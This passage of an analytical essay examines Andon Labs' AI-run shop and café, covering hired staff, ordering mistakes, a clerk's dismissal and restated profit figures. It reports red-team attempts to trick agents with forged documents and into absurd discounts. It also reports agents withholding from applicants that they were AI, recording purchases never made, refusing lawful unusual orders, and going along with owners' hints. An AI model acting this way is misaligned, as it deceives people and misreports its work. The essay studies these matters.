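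Newer agents may be harder to fool. In a test that Lichtenberg described in June 2026, about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues and made a request look official, but Vendo rejected it. This is encouraging after the forged board minutes, though Lichtenberg doesn't report anyone arguing with Vendo for hours, as Long did with Claudius. Vendo was also there to buy items for attendees, so the test is weak evidence of whether it would have resisted requests for discounts.

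Vendo also refused to buy edible insects, though they are legal and some customers would pay for them. An agent can protect itself from tricks by refusing all unusual requests, but much of the trade at Project Vend's shops came from such requests.

Vendo's worst trouble came from the number of orders. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several and recorded some purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent was very good at a single task but was overwhelmed by a hundred at once. Honest customers could cause the same problem in a shop during a busy lunch hour.

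## What hired workers did in the AI-managed shop and café

A shop or a café needs somebody there all day, unlike an office fridge, which people could look after in between other work. The agents running Andon Labs' next two businesses therefore hired staff. Luna hired clerks for Andon Market in San Francisco, and Mona hired baristas for Andon Café in Stockholm. Both agents sent their workers instructions over Slack.

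### Andon Market

Luna started with $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Andon Labs' launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, said Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the shop. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the clerks. It worked by email and phone, and could see the shop through security cameras.

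NBC News reports that Andon Labs came up with the business and that its staff opened the bank and email accounts before Luna started. It also reports that staff approve significant purchases. SFist had described an agent that only needed to stay within its budget and turn a profit. Both reports could be right if Luna could order small items such as candles freely but needed approval for large purchases.

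Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique and credits its motto to "Luna, Owner". Luna described the arrangement more accurately when Sherwood News, a financial news site, asked whether it should receive pay or equity. It replied that Andon Labs had built it and the infrastructure behind the store, so the company owned the outcome. It also said a board of advisers at Andon Labs helped with certain things.

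Luna advertised for clerks on the jobs website Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some applicants work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Some computer science students applied out of curiosity, and Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience, as many human shop managers would have done.

Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. But a clerk who spoke to Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, worked part-time and was one of three people Luna had hired. The staff may have changed between the two reports.

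### Andon Café

Mona had a much smaller budget of about $21,000. Andon Labs told it to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself, though it could ask for new tools. Daily Sabah reports that Mona then set up contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff.

The café's AI chose the coffee beans and set the menu and prices, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). Landymore reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) that it also opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries.

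This setup work is probably the best evidence of competence from either business. Claudius had bought its first stock through a partner in the trial, but Mona had to satisfy utilities, bakeries and Swedish officials who had no stake in its success. It is hard to say how much help Mona had, because Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff who spoke to reporters at the café, could presumably have answered a supplier's question in Swedish or signed a form.

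In late April, Business Today described a single human employee on site. Later reports mention several baristas, who made food and drinks and served customers.

### What people supplied

| Need | The agents' part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Luna designed the store and set its hours | Andon Labs signed both leases |
| Money | Luna and Mona chose what to buy | Andon Labs provided the cash, opened the store's bank account and approved its larger purchases |
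| Employment | Both agents advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and made offers | Andon Labs legally employed the store's clerks and guaranteed their pay |
| Permits | Mona applied for them | Officials examined the applications |
| Daily service | Luna rang up sales by phone, and Mona wrote the menu | Clerks greeted customers and filled shelves, while baristas cooked and served |
| Oversight | Luna watched the store through cameras | Andon Labs watched for illegal or unethical decisions |

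The leases and employment contracts took little time compared with the daily service, but neither business could have opened without them. A three-year lease at $7,500 a month commits the tenant to $270,000, and Luna's whole budget of $100,000 would have covered just over 13 months. The landlord therefore had to rely on Andon Labs for most of the rent, and would have had no obvious reason to sign with an agent that could not cover the full lease and was not a legal entity.

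The clerks were in a similar position. Fortune quotes Andon Labs' promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which the company added, "For now." If Luna misspent the payroll, Andon Labs would still have to pay the clerks. This was a decent way to treat people in an experiment, and it made Luna a safer employer than it would have been by itself. Some applicants might have refused to work for an employer that could run out of money and could not be sued.

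Small businesses often rely on someone else's credibility in this way. For example, a landlord may ask a new shopkeeper's parents to guarantee the rent, even though the parents don't run the shop. Andon Labs went further than a guarantor because it was itself the tenant and the employer, so it alone would be liable for any debts if Luna failed.

### At the counter

Andon Market has no human cashiers. A customer picks up a corded telephone and tells Luna what they want to buy. Luna then creates the transaction on a nearby iPad, which takes card payments.

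The clerks do most of the remaining work. Axios quotes Felix Johnson, the store lead, as saying, "We're not pushing sales." That attitude is unusual in a shop whose only goal is profit, but it makes sense because the staff's pay doesn't depend on sales and visitors have often come to see the AI.

iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes a spring visit when the shop had few customers and two employees who did not seem to be doing anything. Luna had cameras that could have shown it the same scene. One visit is weak evidence of how busy the shop usually was, but a human owner who saw two idle clerks would probably have cut a shift or found them something to do.

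In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, wanted to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. A clerk was present but could not accept cash, a card, PayPal or Venmo because nobody had authorized the clerk to take payment.

The two visitors spent about two weeks trying to complete the purchase by email. Payment links failed, Luna's instructions contradicted each other, and some of their messages got no reply. The mugs were broken when they arrived.

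In most of the vending incidents, people rescued the agent from its mistakes, but here the clerk standing next to the goods could easily have made the sale and wasn't allowed to. The lost sale is therefore a fair example of how Luna works without support. It is weaker evidence of what an AI manager would cost an ordinary shop, where the owner would surely give the clerk a card reader for such occasions.

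### Mistakes the staff had to deal with

Luna lost the staff schedule the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask whether anyone could come in. Petersson, the Andon Labs co-founder, called this ironic because it was the day the shop most needed to be ready.

Scheduling trouble also closed the store for three days, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), published 15 days after the opening. The rent for those days was about $750, and the store lost sales while interest in it was unusually high. The clerks had to find out from an unreliable manager whether they were working.

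Luna also kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale in the shop. Luna can't handle goods itself, so a clerk must have unpacked and displayed them. Selling them was a reasonable way to try to recover the money, though probably few customers at a boutique that sells art prints want toilet covers.

In the Stockholm café's first week of inventory, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Andon Labs' account. When the baristas said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

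Mona also decided that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly and ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Other deliveries included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. The baristas displayed some of the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

Andon Labs blamed the café's ordering problems on Mona's limited context window, but forgotten orders can't explain the eggs. Mona ordered them before finding out what the kitchen could cook, and asking a barista would have prevented the mistake. Mona also seems to have reasoned badly about a real problem when ordering canned tomatoes, which keep longer than fresh ones but are no use in a fresh sandwich.

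A barista who placed the orders would have been in the kitchen and would almost certainly have noticed that it had no stove. Separating the ordering from the cooking gave the staff work that they would not normally have in a small café.

On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The accounts would show the cost of the surplus bread but not the lost sandwich sales, or the baristas' work of telling customers there were no sandwiches.

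The staff's objections to the oven plan protected more than the eggs, which could have exploded and burned somebody or damaged an expensive appliance. The baristas had no special role in the experiment and objected simply because they knew how a kitchen works. Most of their corrections were probably of this kind, and Andon Labs would have a record of those they sent over Slack.

### People outside the experiment

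The clerks and baristas were paid to deal with the agents, but other people did so without pay, some of them unknowingly.

Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked directly. It said that mentioning this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This makes commercial sense, but it means withholding a fact because applicants might care about it. Someone who would never have worked for an AI could have spent time applying and interviewing before finding out.

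Luna also tried to hire a painter for the storefront and chose one in Afghanistan. The Next Web suspects that Luna had trouble with the location menu on Yelp, a site for finding local businesses, and selected a country near the top of the alphabetical list.

In Stockholm, Mona drew a sketch for a permit application that went to the police. Willison objects to experiments like this because they take up the time of people outside the company, who never agreed to take part. An official who receives a useless drawing still has to look at it, reply and perhaps examine a second version.

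Suppliers had some of the same trouble. The one that received Mona's ten separate orders presumably had to pick and pack each one, though it collected delivery fees.

The harm is easy to exaggerate. Human café owners also send officials bad sketches, and the police probably lost less than an hour. Suppliers can protect themselves by not replying, and Luna complained in its post for Andon Market about vendors who had done so.

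Willison's objection becomes stronger as the number of agents grows. A person who has to draw each sketch will usually try to get it right, while an agent can send another attempt with almost no effort. One such café is a novelty to a permit office, but a thousand would require more officials. Taxpayers would pay for them, so the expense would not appear in Andon Labs' accounts.

### A late clerk and a lost handbook

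In mid-August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire a clerk, and said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. The clerk had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Luna had written the attendance policy months before. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days were supposed to trigger a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The clerk was on time for only six of the 23 shifts, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. Unless some of the lateness was excused or the shifts were far apart, Luna should have sent the warning around then.

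Luna noticed the clerk's lateness, gave the clerk warnings and arranged additional training. But the employee handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, and it took no action under the employment contract. This continued until Andon Labs stepped in.

The company told Luna to carry out "a deep memory search" for its own guidelines and asked it to consider whether the clerk was "really the right fit". Luna found the policy and reassessed the case. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning, then decided that the company should "part ways" with the clerk. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the clerk, since only the legal employer could end the contract.

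Humans reviewed the dismissal, but the decision was still largely Luna's. Many chains require a store manager to get head office approval before firing anyone, and the manager still makes the decision. Petersson said Andon Labs would have stopped an illegal or unethical dismissal, and that this one was neither. That is a fairly narrow check, similar to one a personnel department might make.

The reminder matters much more. Andon Labs chose the moment, pointed Luna to the relevant rule and asked a leading question. When an employer asks whether somebody who is late three times out of four is really the right fit, most managers will understand what the employer thinks. Claude models also tend to go along with what people seem to want, as Claudius's customers had discovered. Luna may have judged the case on its merits, but the exchange can't show whether it did.

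Andon Labs openly described in its post a single event in which it had to remind Luna to act. The company said the result still changed its view of AI, because it had not been sure current models would choose to fire someone.

Andon Labs also replayed the case with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This suggests that the dismissal was not specific to one model. But if the replays included the same pointed question, they tested how models respond to a hint from the owner. To find out whether a model would act without that hint, the company would have to give it only the attendance records.

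Reports differ on which model Luna was. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran the store when it opened, and The Star names the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have upgraded Luna over the summer, in which case one model could have written the handbook and another enforced it.

Petersson said that a human manager would have fired the clerk much sooner. He is probably right about most shops, and the delay suggests that Luna was a lenient manager. This somewhat reassured him, because the fear had been that an AI manager would be more ruthless than a person. He also warned that companies increasingly train models to be ruthless and pursue goals, so a later version of Luna might be less lenient.

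A forgetful manager can also be unfair to workers without being ruthless. The clerk had been late for months without formal consequences and could reasonably have believed that the rule no longer applied. Then the owner reminded the manager of the rule, and the clerk lost the job. Human managers sometimes enforce rules just as unevenly, but rarely because they have forgotten the handbook.

The Next Web's claim that every important decision Luna has made followed a human prompt seems too strong. Andon Labs told Luna to open a store, but nobody appears to have told it which applicants to reject or which books to stock, and those decisions shaped the business at least as much as one dismissal.

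### What the workers said

A part-time clerk who had worked at Andon Market since it opened told Pirate Wires it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna, the manager, as "a damn near non-entity". He seems to have meant this cheerfully, but it reflects fairly badly on Luna's management.

If Luna was barely noticeable, the clerks must have settled most small questions themselves, such as where to put the new candles, what to recommend to a customer, and what to do when the counter telephone didn't work. This kind of initiative is normal in any shop, and good managers encourage it. But Luna may have left these decisions to the clerks because it had no information about them, rather than on purpose.

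Ynetnews's report is much more negative, saying that employees found it "nauseating" and "disgusting" to answer to an algorithm, but it does not name them or say how many there were. The clerk's account in Pirate Wires is better evidence because it covers several months in one identifiable job, though he was also anonymous and had an easy job to protect. The two reports may both be accurate, since someone can dislike the idea of an AI boss and still find the work undemanding.

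The pay was reasonable for shop work. The Star reported in April that Johnson earned $24 an hour, nearly $5 above the city's minimum wage, without health benefits. Fortune mentions fair wages and full legal protections, which fits these terms if the protections don't include health insurance.

An experienced clerk could be worth more to an AI manager than to a human one. A human owner who visits the store can see that a display is untidy or that a delivery has gone to the wrong address. Luna depended on its cameras and on what the staff chose to tell it, so a careless team could have hidden a great deal from it. Conscientious staff could also have made Luna look like a much better manager than it was.

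### Customers who came for the story

Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market the startup behind it. He admits that his own article helps with the marketing.

The shop promoted this coverage on its website, which said the *New York Times* had put it on the front page in April 2026 and also listed *USA Today* and NBC News. An ordinary boutique selling candles and greeting cards could not expect such attention in its first month, and the shop could not have bought comparable publicity with its $100,000 budget.

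In a post written 13 days after the opening, Luna acknowledged that some customers came because they were curious about AI. It wrote that novelty "brings people in once" and that curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease. It also reported growing revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a new book club. The deals and the book club would be sensible ways to bring people back, but the shop had just been in the national news, so two weeks of growth was almost no evidence that customers would return.

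Some of the curious visitors bought nothing, but clerks still had to look after them. The store also gave away morning coffee and stickers. The publicity therefore increased the store's work more than its sales, though it probably still helped on balance.

Business Today claimed in April that most of the café's customers did not know an AI managed it. That may have been true of people walking past, but reporters began visiting within days of the opening, and a shelf labeled "Hall of Shame" was a fairly strong clue that an AI was in charge. In a May headline, PYMNTS reported that business had "boomed" after Andon Labs handed the café to an AI.

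The café's sales had fallen to fewer than ten on most days by November, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. It had taken in $5,700 by early May, or roughly $300 a day. Even if ten customers spent $10 each, the café would earn only $100 a day, so its revenue has probably fallen by at least two-thirds.

Fading publicity is the most likely cause of the drop in sales. Cold weather may also have emptied the outdoor seats, and people who found no sandwiches in spring may not have come back. The change of model may have played a part too. Whatever the cause, sales from the opening weeks are a bad guide to what an AI-run café can earn after the novelty wears off.

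### The store's money

Andon Market's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200 when Ynetnews reported on the dismissal. The $60,000 that SFGate's reporter gave in September may be the same balance, rounded, so the two figures are not evidence that the losses had slowed.

Petersson attributed the losses to Luna's leniency and lack of business intuition. Leniency toward the late clerk can explain very little of the loss, and rent and stock contributed far more. If the clerk had been a full hour late on all 17 occasions and received full pay, the missing time would have cost $408 at Johnson's rate, about 1% of the total loss.

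The balance is surprisingly high for a shop with these expenses. Four months' rent comes to $30,000. The store is open 56 hours a week, according to its website, so staffing it with one clerk at $24 an hour would cost $1,344 a week, or about $23,000 over four months. Luna also spent about $15,000 on inventory early on. These three costs total $68,000, not counting payroll taxes, the mural or a second clerk.

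For its balance to have fallen by only $38,800, the store would have needed about $29,000 in sales over the same period. Its early sales were $2,000. Sales could have grown enough to account for the difference, but Andon Labs may also have paid part of the rent or wages from another account. If it did, the store lost more than the published figure.

The Next Web reports that Andon Labs never expected the store to make a profit. Luna did have that goal, so it is fair to judge Luna by it. But a front-page story and a widely quoted experiment may easily have been worth $40,000 to Andon Labs. The company therefore has little reason to close the store for losing money, so the store's survival is weak evidence that it works as a business.

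### The café's money

By early May, the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000. Andon Labs hoped that most of this was setup costs. Some of it surely was, because a new café has to buy cups and equipment before it opens, and the 3,000 gloves will last a small staff a long time.

Yet the café was still trading on November 12, more than six months later. Its remaining budget and few sales could hardly have covered rent, ingredients and baristas' wages, so Andon Labs almost certainly put in more money or paid some of the bills itself. An independent owner in the same position would probably have had to close during the summer.

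The cost of running Mona adds to the problem. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Tuutti reports that on many days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the café's revenue. On those days, no revenue was left to pay for the coffee or the person who made it.

A larger café could spread this cost over more customers, since reading a supplier's email takes the same number of tokens whether the café sells ten coffees or 300. But this café had so few customers that a barista, who would have known there was no stove, could have done the ordering during quiet hours at no extra cost.

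## What the profit figures leave out

Anthropic and Andon Labs have published three kinds of financial results: a chart of net value for the first office shop, a chart of weekly profits for the later ones, and bank balances for the store and the café. Neither company has published a full list of the costs behind these results. A shop can do well on all three measures if somebody else pays for its labor, its premises or its AI model.

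### What each figure measures

Net value normally means what a business owns minus what it owes. Anthropic did not define it for the phase one chart, but in the caption it attributed the steepest drop to buying metal cubes. If the chart valued stock at cost, exchanging cash for cubes would have left the total unchanged. The chart therefore probably leaves out unsold stock or values it at the price Claudius meant to charge. If it leaves stock out, it understates the shop's value after every large order. Human work would lower the figure only if Andon Labs took its hourly fee out of the shop's money, and it is unclear whether it did.

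The phase two chart gives weekly profits for all the locations combined. Anthropic describes the bad weeks as having a negative profit margin, and separately shows the margin on each of the 15 best-selling products. The margin on a product is normally the share of its price that remains after paying the supplier. Luna, the store's agent, used this method for Sherwood News to calculate a margin of about 28%, or $63, on a tungsten cube that cost $162 and sold for $225. If Anthropic's weekly figures follow the same method, they show how much money was left to pay for everything except the goods.

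Timing may also have made some weeks look better than they were. Claudius could take payment through a link before buying the product, so a week with many advance payments would look profitable if the chart recorded cash as it arrived. Store credit also costs the shop nothing until the customer spends it. But these effects mostly even out over several months, so they can't explain why loss-making weeks became rare.

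A bank balance does not measure profit. It falls when a shop buys candles it may sell next month, and it stays the same when someone else pays the rent. It also doesn't show spending that was covered by sales. If the Stockholm café's sales money went into the same account as its starting budget, figures in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) imply that it had spent about $22,000 by early May, slightly more than the whole budget.

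### Which costs the shops paid

The table lists six costs that somebody had to pay if they arose. "Probably not charged" means that no source mentions a charge and a charge seems unlikely.

| Trial | Restocking | Purchasing time | Engineering | Rent | Wages | Model usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Fee in the prompt, deduction undisclosed | Undisclosed | Probably not charged | Probably not charged | No employees | Undisclosed |
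| Project Vend, phase two | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Probably not charged | Probably not charged | No employees | Undisclosed |
| *Wall Street Journal* machine | Probably not charged | Probably not charged | Probably not charged | Probably not charged | No employees | Undisclosed |
| Andon Market | Part of the clerks' wages | Undisclosed | Probably not charged | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Amount published, deduction undisclosed |
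| Andon Café | Part of the baristas' wages | Undisclosed | Probably not charged | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | None reported | No human help allowed | Probably not charged | No shop premises | No employees | Probably not charged |

The shops paid for some things, such as stock and the café's setup, but no public account confirms that any shop paid any of the six costs in the table.

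Engineering is the cost most clearly missing from the profit figures, since the newspaper's machine started with $1,000, less than a week's pay for an engineer. The office machines stood in their customers' buildings, and neither company mentions charging rent for the space.

The time people spend on purchasing is harder to judge because Andon Labs has not published any bills for its help with ordering. According to Moneywise, the company's operations team approves the store's larger purchases. This probably takes little time in most weeks, but it is skilled work that an independent shop would have to pay for.

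Some help was too informal to bill. In its acknowledgments for phase two, Anthropic thanks Amritha Kini and Ryan O'Holleran for "some sales advice". An hour of advice from someone who understands sales could easily be worth more to a small shop than an hour of restocking.

Andon Market is the only shop with a published total for the cost of model usage. *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a German article by Schäfer that draws on a report in *Der Spiegel*, puts it at about $26,000 over roughly four months. In the same period, the store sold 800 products for about $25,000. The average product brought in about $31 and required more than $32 worth of computing, not counting what the store paid for the product itself.

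The Million-Bench contest hints that Andon Labs may leave the cost of model usage out of its profit figures. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra spent $65 per business on advertising. It lost an average of $89 per business without selling anything, which leaves $24 for everything else over 77 hours. At Luna's rate, 77 hours of model usage would have cost about $680. Astra did much less work than Luna, and a different company sets its prices, but $24 still seems too little to have covered a leading model's usage.

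### How to restate the profit

The restated profit can be written as a formula:

Restated profit = reported profit − (unbilled hours × wage) − other uncharged costs − prevented losses + losses caused by organized testers

The reported profit is an uncertain starting point if nobody knows which costs it includes. For phase two, outsiders would also have to read the figure off a chart.

Unbilled work is best valued at the wage the shop would have to pay someone else to do it. If a founder of Andon Labs carries a crate of cola to the fridge, the shop should pay a stocker's wage. About $25 an hour seems reasonable in San Francisco, since the lead clerk at Andon Market earned $24. Purchasing needs more judgment and could cost $40 an hour.

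The number of hours is much less certain than the wage. If restocking took between two and eight hours a week, its weekly cost would be between $50 and $200 at $25 an hour. Changing the wage by a few dollars would make little difference by comparison. Andon Labs could probably reconstruct the hours fairly well from Slack messages and delivery dates.

Other uncharged costs include floor space, electricity, equipment and model usage. Model usage should be the easiest to find, because the AI companies bill for it. Equipment takes more work, because an accountant has to decide how many years a fridge or a laser etching machine will last and charge the shop a weekly share of the price.

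Prevented losses are the least certain part of the formula. If nobody had objected to a deal, the agent might have noticed the problem itself a day later, or the supplier might have turned down the order.

A shop also can't lose more money than it has. The agent that offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 reported an account balance of about $1,001, so cancelling its Happy Hour orders saved the shop at most about $1,000. It may have saved almost nothing, since most of the balance seems to have come from a customer whom the agent let pay in store credit.

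Subtracting prevented losses from profit shows what the agent would have earned if people had done the manual work but not corrected its decisions. That calculation should leave out the cost of time spent on corrections, because nobody would have made them. A calculation of what the shop earned with human help should deduct the cost of that time but not the prevented losses.

The last term adds back what organized testers cost the shop, such as goods that journalists got for free with forged documents. It should leave out ordinary cheating that any shop might face. Some cases belong in neither correction because the two would cancel out. If the people who persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 were testing it, the formula would subtract the loss that Andon Labs prevented and then add the same amount back.

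This formula would still somewhat overstate how well the Project Vend shops did, because it includes the profit on novelties that few people outside an AI company would buy.

### An invented week

In an invented example, an office shop's sales in one week exceed the cost of its goods by $300. One person spends five hours restocking at $25 an hour ($125), and another spends three hours checking and placing orders at $40 an hour ($120). After paying both, the shop has $55 left. If a colleague also talked the agent out of a deal that would have lost $100, the shop would have lost $45 without that intervention.

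At $25 an hour, 12 unbilled hours would erase the whole $300 margin. Phase two had at least four machines, so that is about three hours a week per machine. People could plausibly have spent that long receiving parcels, filling shelves and answering Slack messages, but they may also have spent much less.

An unusually profitable week might pay for more labor. If the shop had met Seymour Cash's quarterly revenue target of $15,000 at a 50% margin, it would have had about $577 a week left after paying for the goods, enough for 23 hours of labor at $25 an hour. Anthropic does not say how close the shop came to the target by the end of the quarter.

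By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven machines had made a little over $14,000 in total sales. At a 50% margin, that would have left about $7,000, enough to pay for 280 hours of restocking at $25 an hour, or 40 hours per machine over the whole time it had been running. The actual margin was probably much lower, since the company reported no meaningful profit from any of its agents.

By this standard, some of the best-known interventions involved little money. Under the onion contract, a price rise of 20 cents a pound on 400 pounds would have cost the shop $80, the cost of a little more than three hours of restocking.

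Even $80 may be too much to subtract. If onion prices had fallen by 20 cents, the shop would have earned $80, so if the contract's fixed price was a fair estimate of the January price, the expected loss was close to zero. Someone restating the accounts afterward could look up what onions cost that January. Most prevented losses can't be checked this way because they depend on what the agent or a customer would have done next.

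### What Andon Market's balance can include

Schäfer puts the store's balance at just under $62,000 after about four months. If all $25,000 in sales revenue went into the account and Andon Labs added nothing, about $63,000 had left the account by then.

The calculation below assumes two clerks each working 40 hours a week at $24 an hour. The stock figure covers only what Luna had spent by late April, as reported in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026).

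| Item, over about four months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 |
| Sales | +$25,000 |
| Rent at $7,500 a month | −$30,000 |
| Two full-time wages | −$33,000 |
| Early stock | −$15,000 |
| Model usage | −$26,000 |
| Balance after all these costs | $21,000 |
| Reported balance | About $62,000 |

The reported balance is about $41,000 too high to include all the store's costs. Rent and two full-time wages alone would have used up the whole $63,000, leaving nothing for stock. Luna almost certainly bought the stock with the store's money, so the balance can't also include both the full rent and two full-time wages at this rate.

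The clerks may have worked less than the calculation assumes. Keeping one clerk in the store during its opening hours would have cost about $23,000 over four months, instead of $33,000. The founders told Good Morning America that members of Andon Labs' own team did the shop work at first, so the payroll may also have started late. The team's labor was another cost that the store probably did not pay.

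With one clerk on duty at a time, two explanations fit the balance reasonably well. The store would have $57,000 left if it paid for wages, early stock and rent but not model usage, and $61,000 if it paid for model usage instead of rent. The second figure is closer to the balance, but the estimates are too rough for a $4,000 difference to settle the question. The founders mentioned the rent alongside the store's spending on stock, which slightly favors the first explanation.

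Luna probably also bought more stock after April. It told Sherwood News that its tea and chocolate often had margins of 30% to 40%. At a 35% margin, goods that sold for $25,000 would have cost about $16,000, and the store still had to keep its shelves stocked. More spending on stock would leave less of the balance for the other costs.

It is still unknown which bills the store's account paid, how many hours the clerks worked, and whether Andon Labs added money. The company is otherwise fairly open about the store. A small screen in the shop shows customers how the business is doing, and Andon Labs' website lists the store's finances, models and prompts. Listing rent, wages and model usage separately would answer most of the remaining questions.

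None of these uncertainties could make the store profitable. At a 35% margin, sales of $25,000 leave $8,750 after paying for the goods, which is little more than one month's rent. To cover the rent and two full-time clerks, the store would need sales of about $45,000 a month, but it averaged a little over $6,000. Charging every cost in the table would roughly double the loss, from $38,000 to $79,000. The remaining $21,000 would have lasted only about another month at the same rate.

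### The same fridge with a human manager

The restated profit alone may not be a fair measure of the agent, because it charges Claudius for restocking, which a fridge with a human manager needs too. If a fridge can't earn enough to pay its stocker, the business is too small for any manager to make it profitable.

A fair comparison between an AI-run shop and a human-run one charges both the same restocking labor. That cost cancels out, so the difference in profit depends on each manager's margin and management costs. The AI's management costs include model usage and the time people spend checking purchases and correcting mistakes, while the human's are mainly wages. Anthropic similarly wrote after phase one that an AI manager would not have to be perfect, only competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases.

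Suppose that in the invented week a human manager would earn the same $300 margin and spend four hours, at $40 an hour, choosing, pricing and ordering stock. After paying $125 for restocking and $160 for management, the shop would have $15 left. With the agent, it pays the same $125 for restocking, $120 for three hours of purchasing and perhaps $30 for model usage, which leaves $25. The shop is $10 better off with the agent, but a few careless discounts could easily reverse that.

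Most of the possible savings in this example are in the purchasing hours. If the agent could buy things without a person, the shop would keep $145 a week. It could lose $100 on a bad deal every week and still have $45, more than it earned with a person checking. But selling one $1,000 laptop for $5 would cost it almost seven weeks of profit. The value of purchase approval therefore depends mostly on how often the agent would make a very expensive mistake.

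Model usage for Luna, the agent at Andon Market, cost an average of $6,500 a month, as much as a full-time manager earning about $37.50 an hour, before payroll taxes. The store lead's pay of $24 an hour would come to about $4,200 a month for full-time work. An owner could probably have promoted an experienced clerk to manager, paid them considerably more than $24 an hour, and still spent less than Luna cost.

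But Luna may have used more computing than the job required. Schäfer reports that Luna is prompted to work proactively around the clock, although the store needs few decisions in the middle of the night. An owner could cut costs by having Luna check messages less often or by giving simple tasks to a cheaper model. Token prices may also fall, while a human manager's wages probably won't.

Restocking labor may also differ between the two versions of a shop. Luna wanted no price tags and wanted customers to call it about every price, but the clerks ignored this instruction and labeled the goods themselves. Labeling goods is ordinary shop work, but the clerks also did part of a manager's job by deciding that the shop needed visible prices. Unusual special orders can also create more parcels than filling a fridge with cola would. Extra work caused by the agent's choices should count as part of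 its management cost.

The quality of management matters as well as its cost. Luna had still not obtained permits for the store's awning and sign, and an employee believed a human would have done so long before. It also charged $48 for a book with a printed price of $25. Both probably reduced sales, though nobody can say by how much without a similar human-run store for comparison.

### Research costs and running costs

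Some of the unbilled work would disappear if nobody were studying the agents. A reasonable way to identify this work is to ask whether an owner who wanted only profit would pay for it. That owner would pay for restocking, ordering and the model's usage, but not for a long conversation to find out whether an agent would admit to lying.

Andon Labs' monitoring is harder to classify. Some of it, such as prompting each agent daily to reflect on its goals and actions, was for safety research. But an ordinary owner would also want to know if an agent was promising customers refunds it couldn't pay, so part of the monitoring is a running cost.

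Purchase approval is partly a safety measure, but the shops also depended on it while the agents could not pay for orders themselves. The labor it requires should count as a running cost until they can. If later agents can buy goods safely without approval, the shops will save that labor, but the labor spent on earlier purchases should still be counted.

A shop's weekly share of engineering costs depends heavily on how many shops use the work and for how long. In another invented example, suppose 100 hours of engineering at $100 an hour produced a tool that seven machines used for a year. Each machine's share of the $10,000 would be about $27 a week. If only one machine used the tool, and it closed after ten weeks, its share would be $1,000 a week.

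Free goods for organized testers are also a research expense. An outside security firm would have charged Anthropic a fee to try to trick Claudius, whereas the testers received part of their payment as snacks and metal cubes. Adding those losses back to the shop's profit moves them to the research budget, which should also include the engineers' experiments and the time spent studying the results.

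## How much the help takes away from claims of autonomy

An accountant can subtract unbilled work from a shop's profit, but there is no similar sum for the agent's autonomy. The right discount depends on what someone claims the agent did. It is easy to confuse three claims about these shops:

- An agent can make routine shop decisions, such as what to stock and what to charge.
- A shop can run with no human decision-makers.
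- An AI could earn money without anyone knowingly cooperating with it.

The same trial can be decent evidence for one of these claims and almost no evidence for another.

### Routine shop decisions

Physical work by humans barely weakens the claim that an agent can make these decisions. When the baristas in Stockholm unpacked 120 eggs that they had no stove to cook, the order was Mona's mistake, as it would have been if a robot had unpacked them. The agent likewise gets the credit for a good order, whoever unpacks it. People who fill shelves also tell the agent what is on them, but a human manager working from an office depends on that too.

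Backlund told Good Morning America that Luna understood the basics of buying items, setting reasonable prices and finding people to run the store. "She can do all of those tasks individually," he said, though he thought a more strategic element might be missing.

The café gives a good example of what he may have meant. In his 2026 conference talk, Petersson said his team asked the GPT model running the café to justify its opening hours. The model looked at past sales and concluded that the hours were the best possible, because the café had sold nothing at other times. But the café had never been open at other times. No helper had any part in this reasoning, so the error was entirely the agent's.

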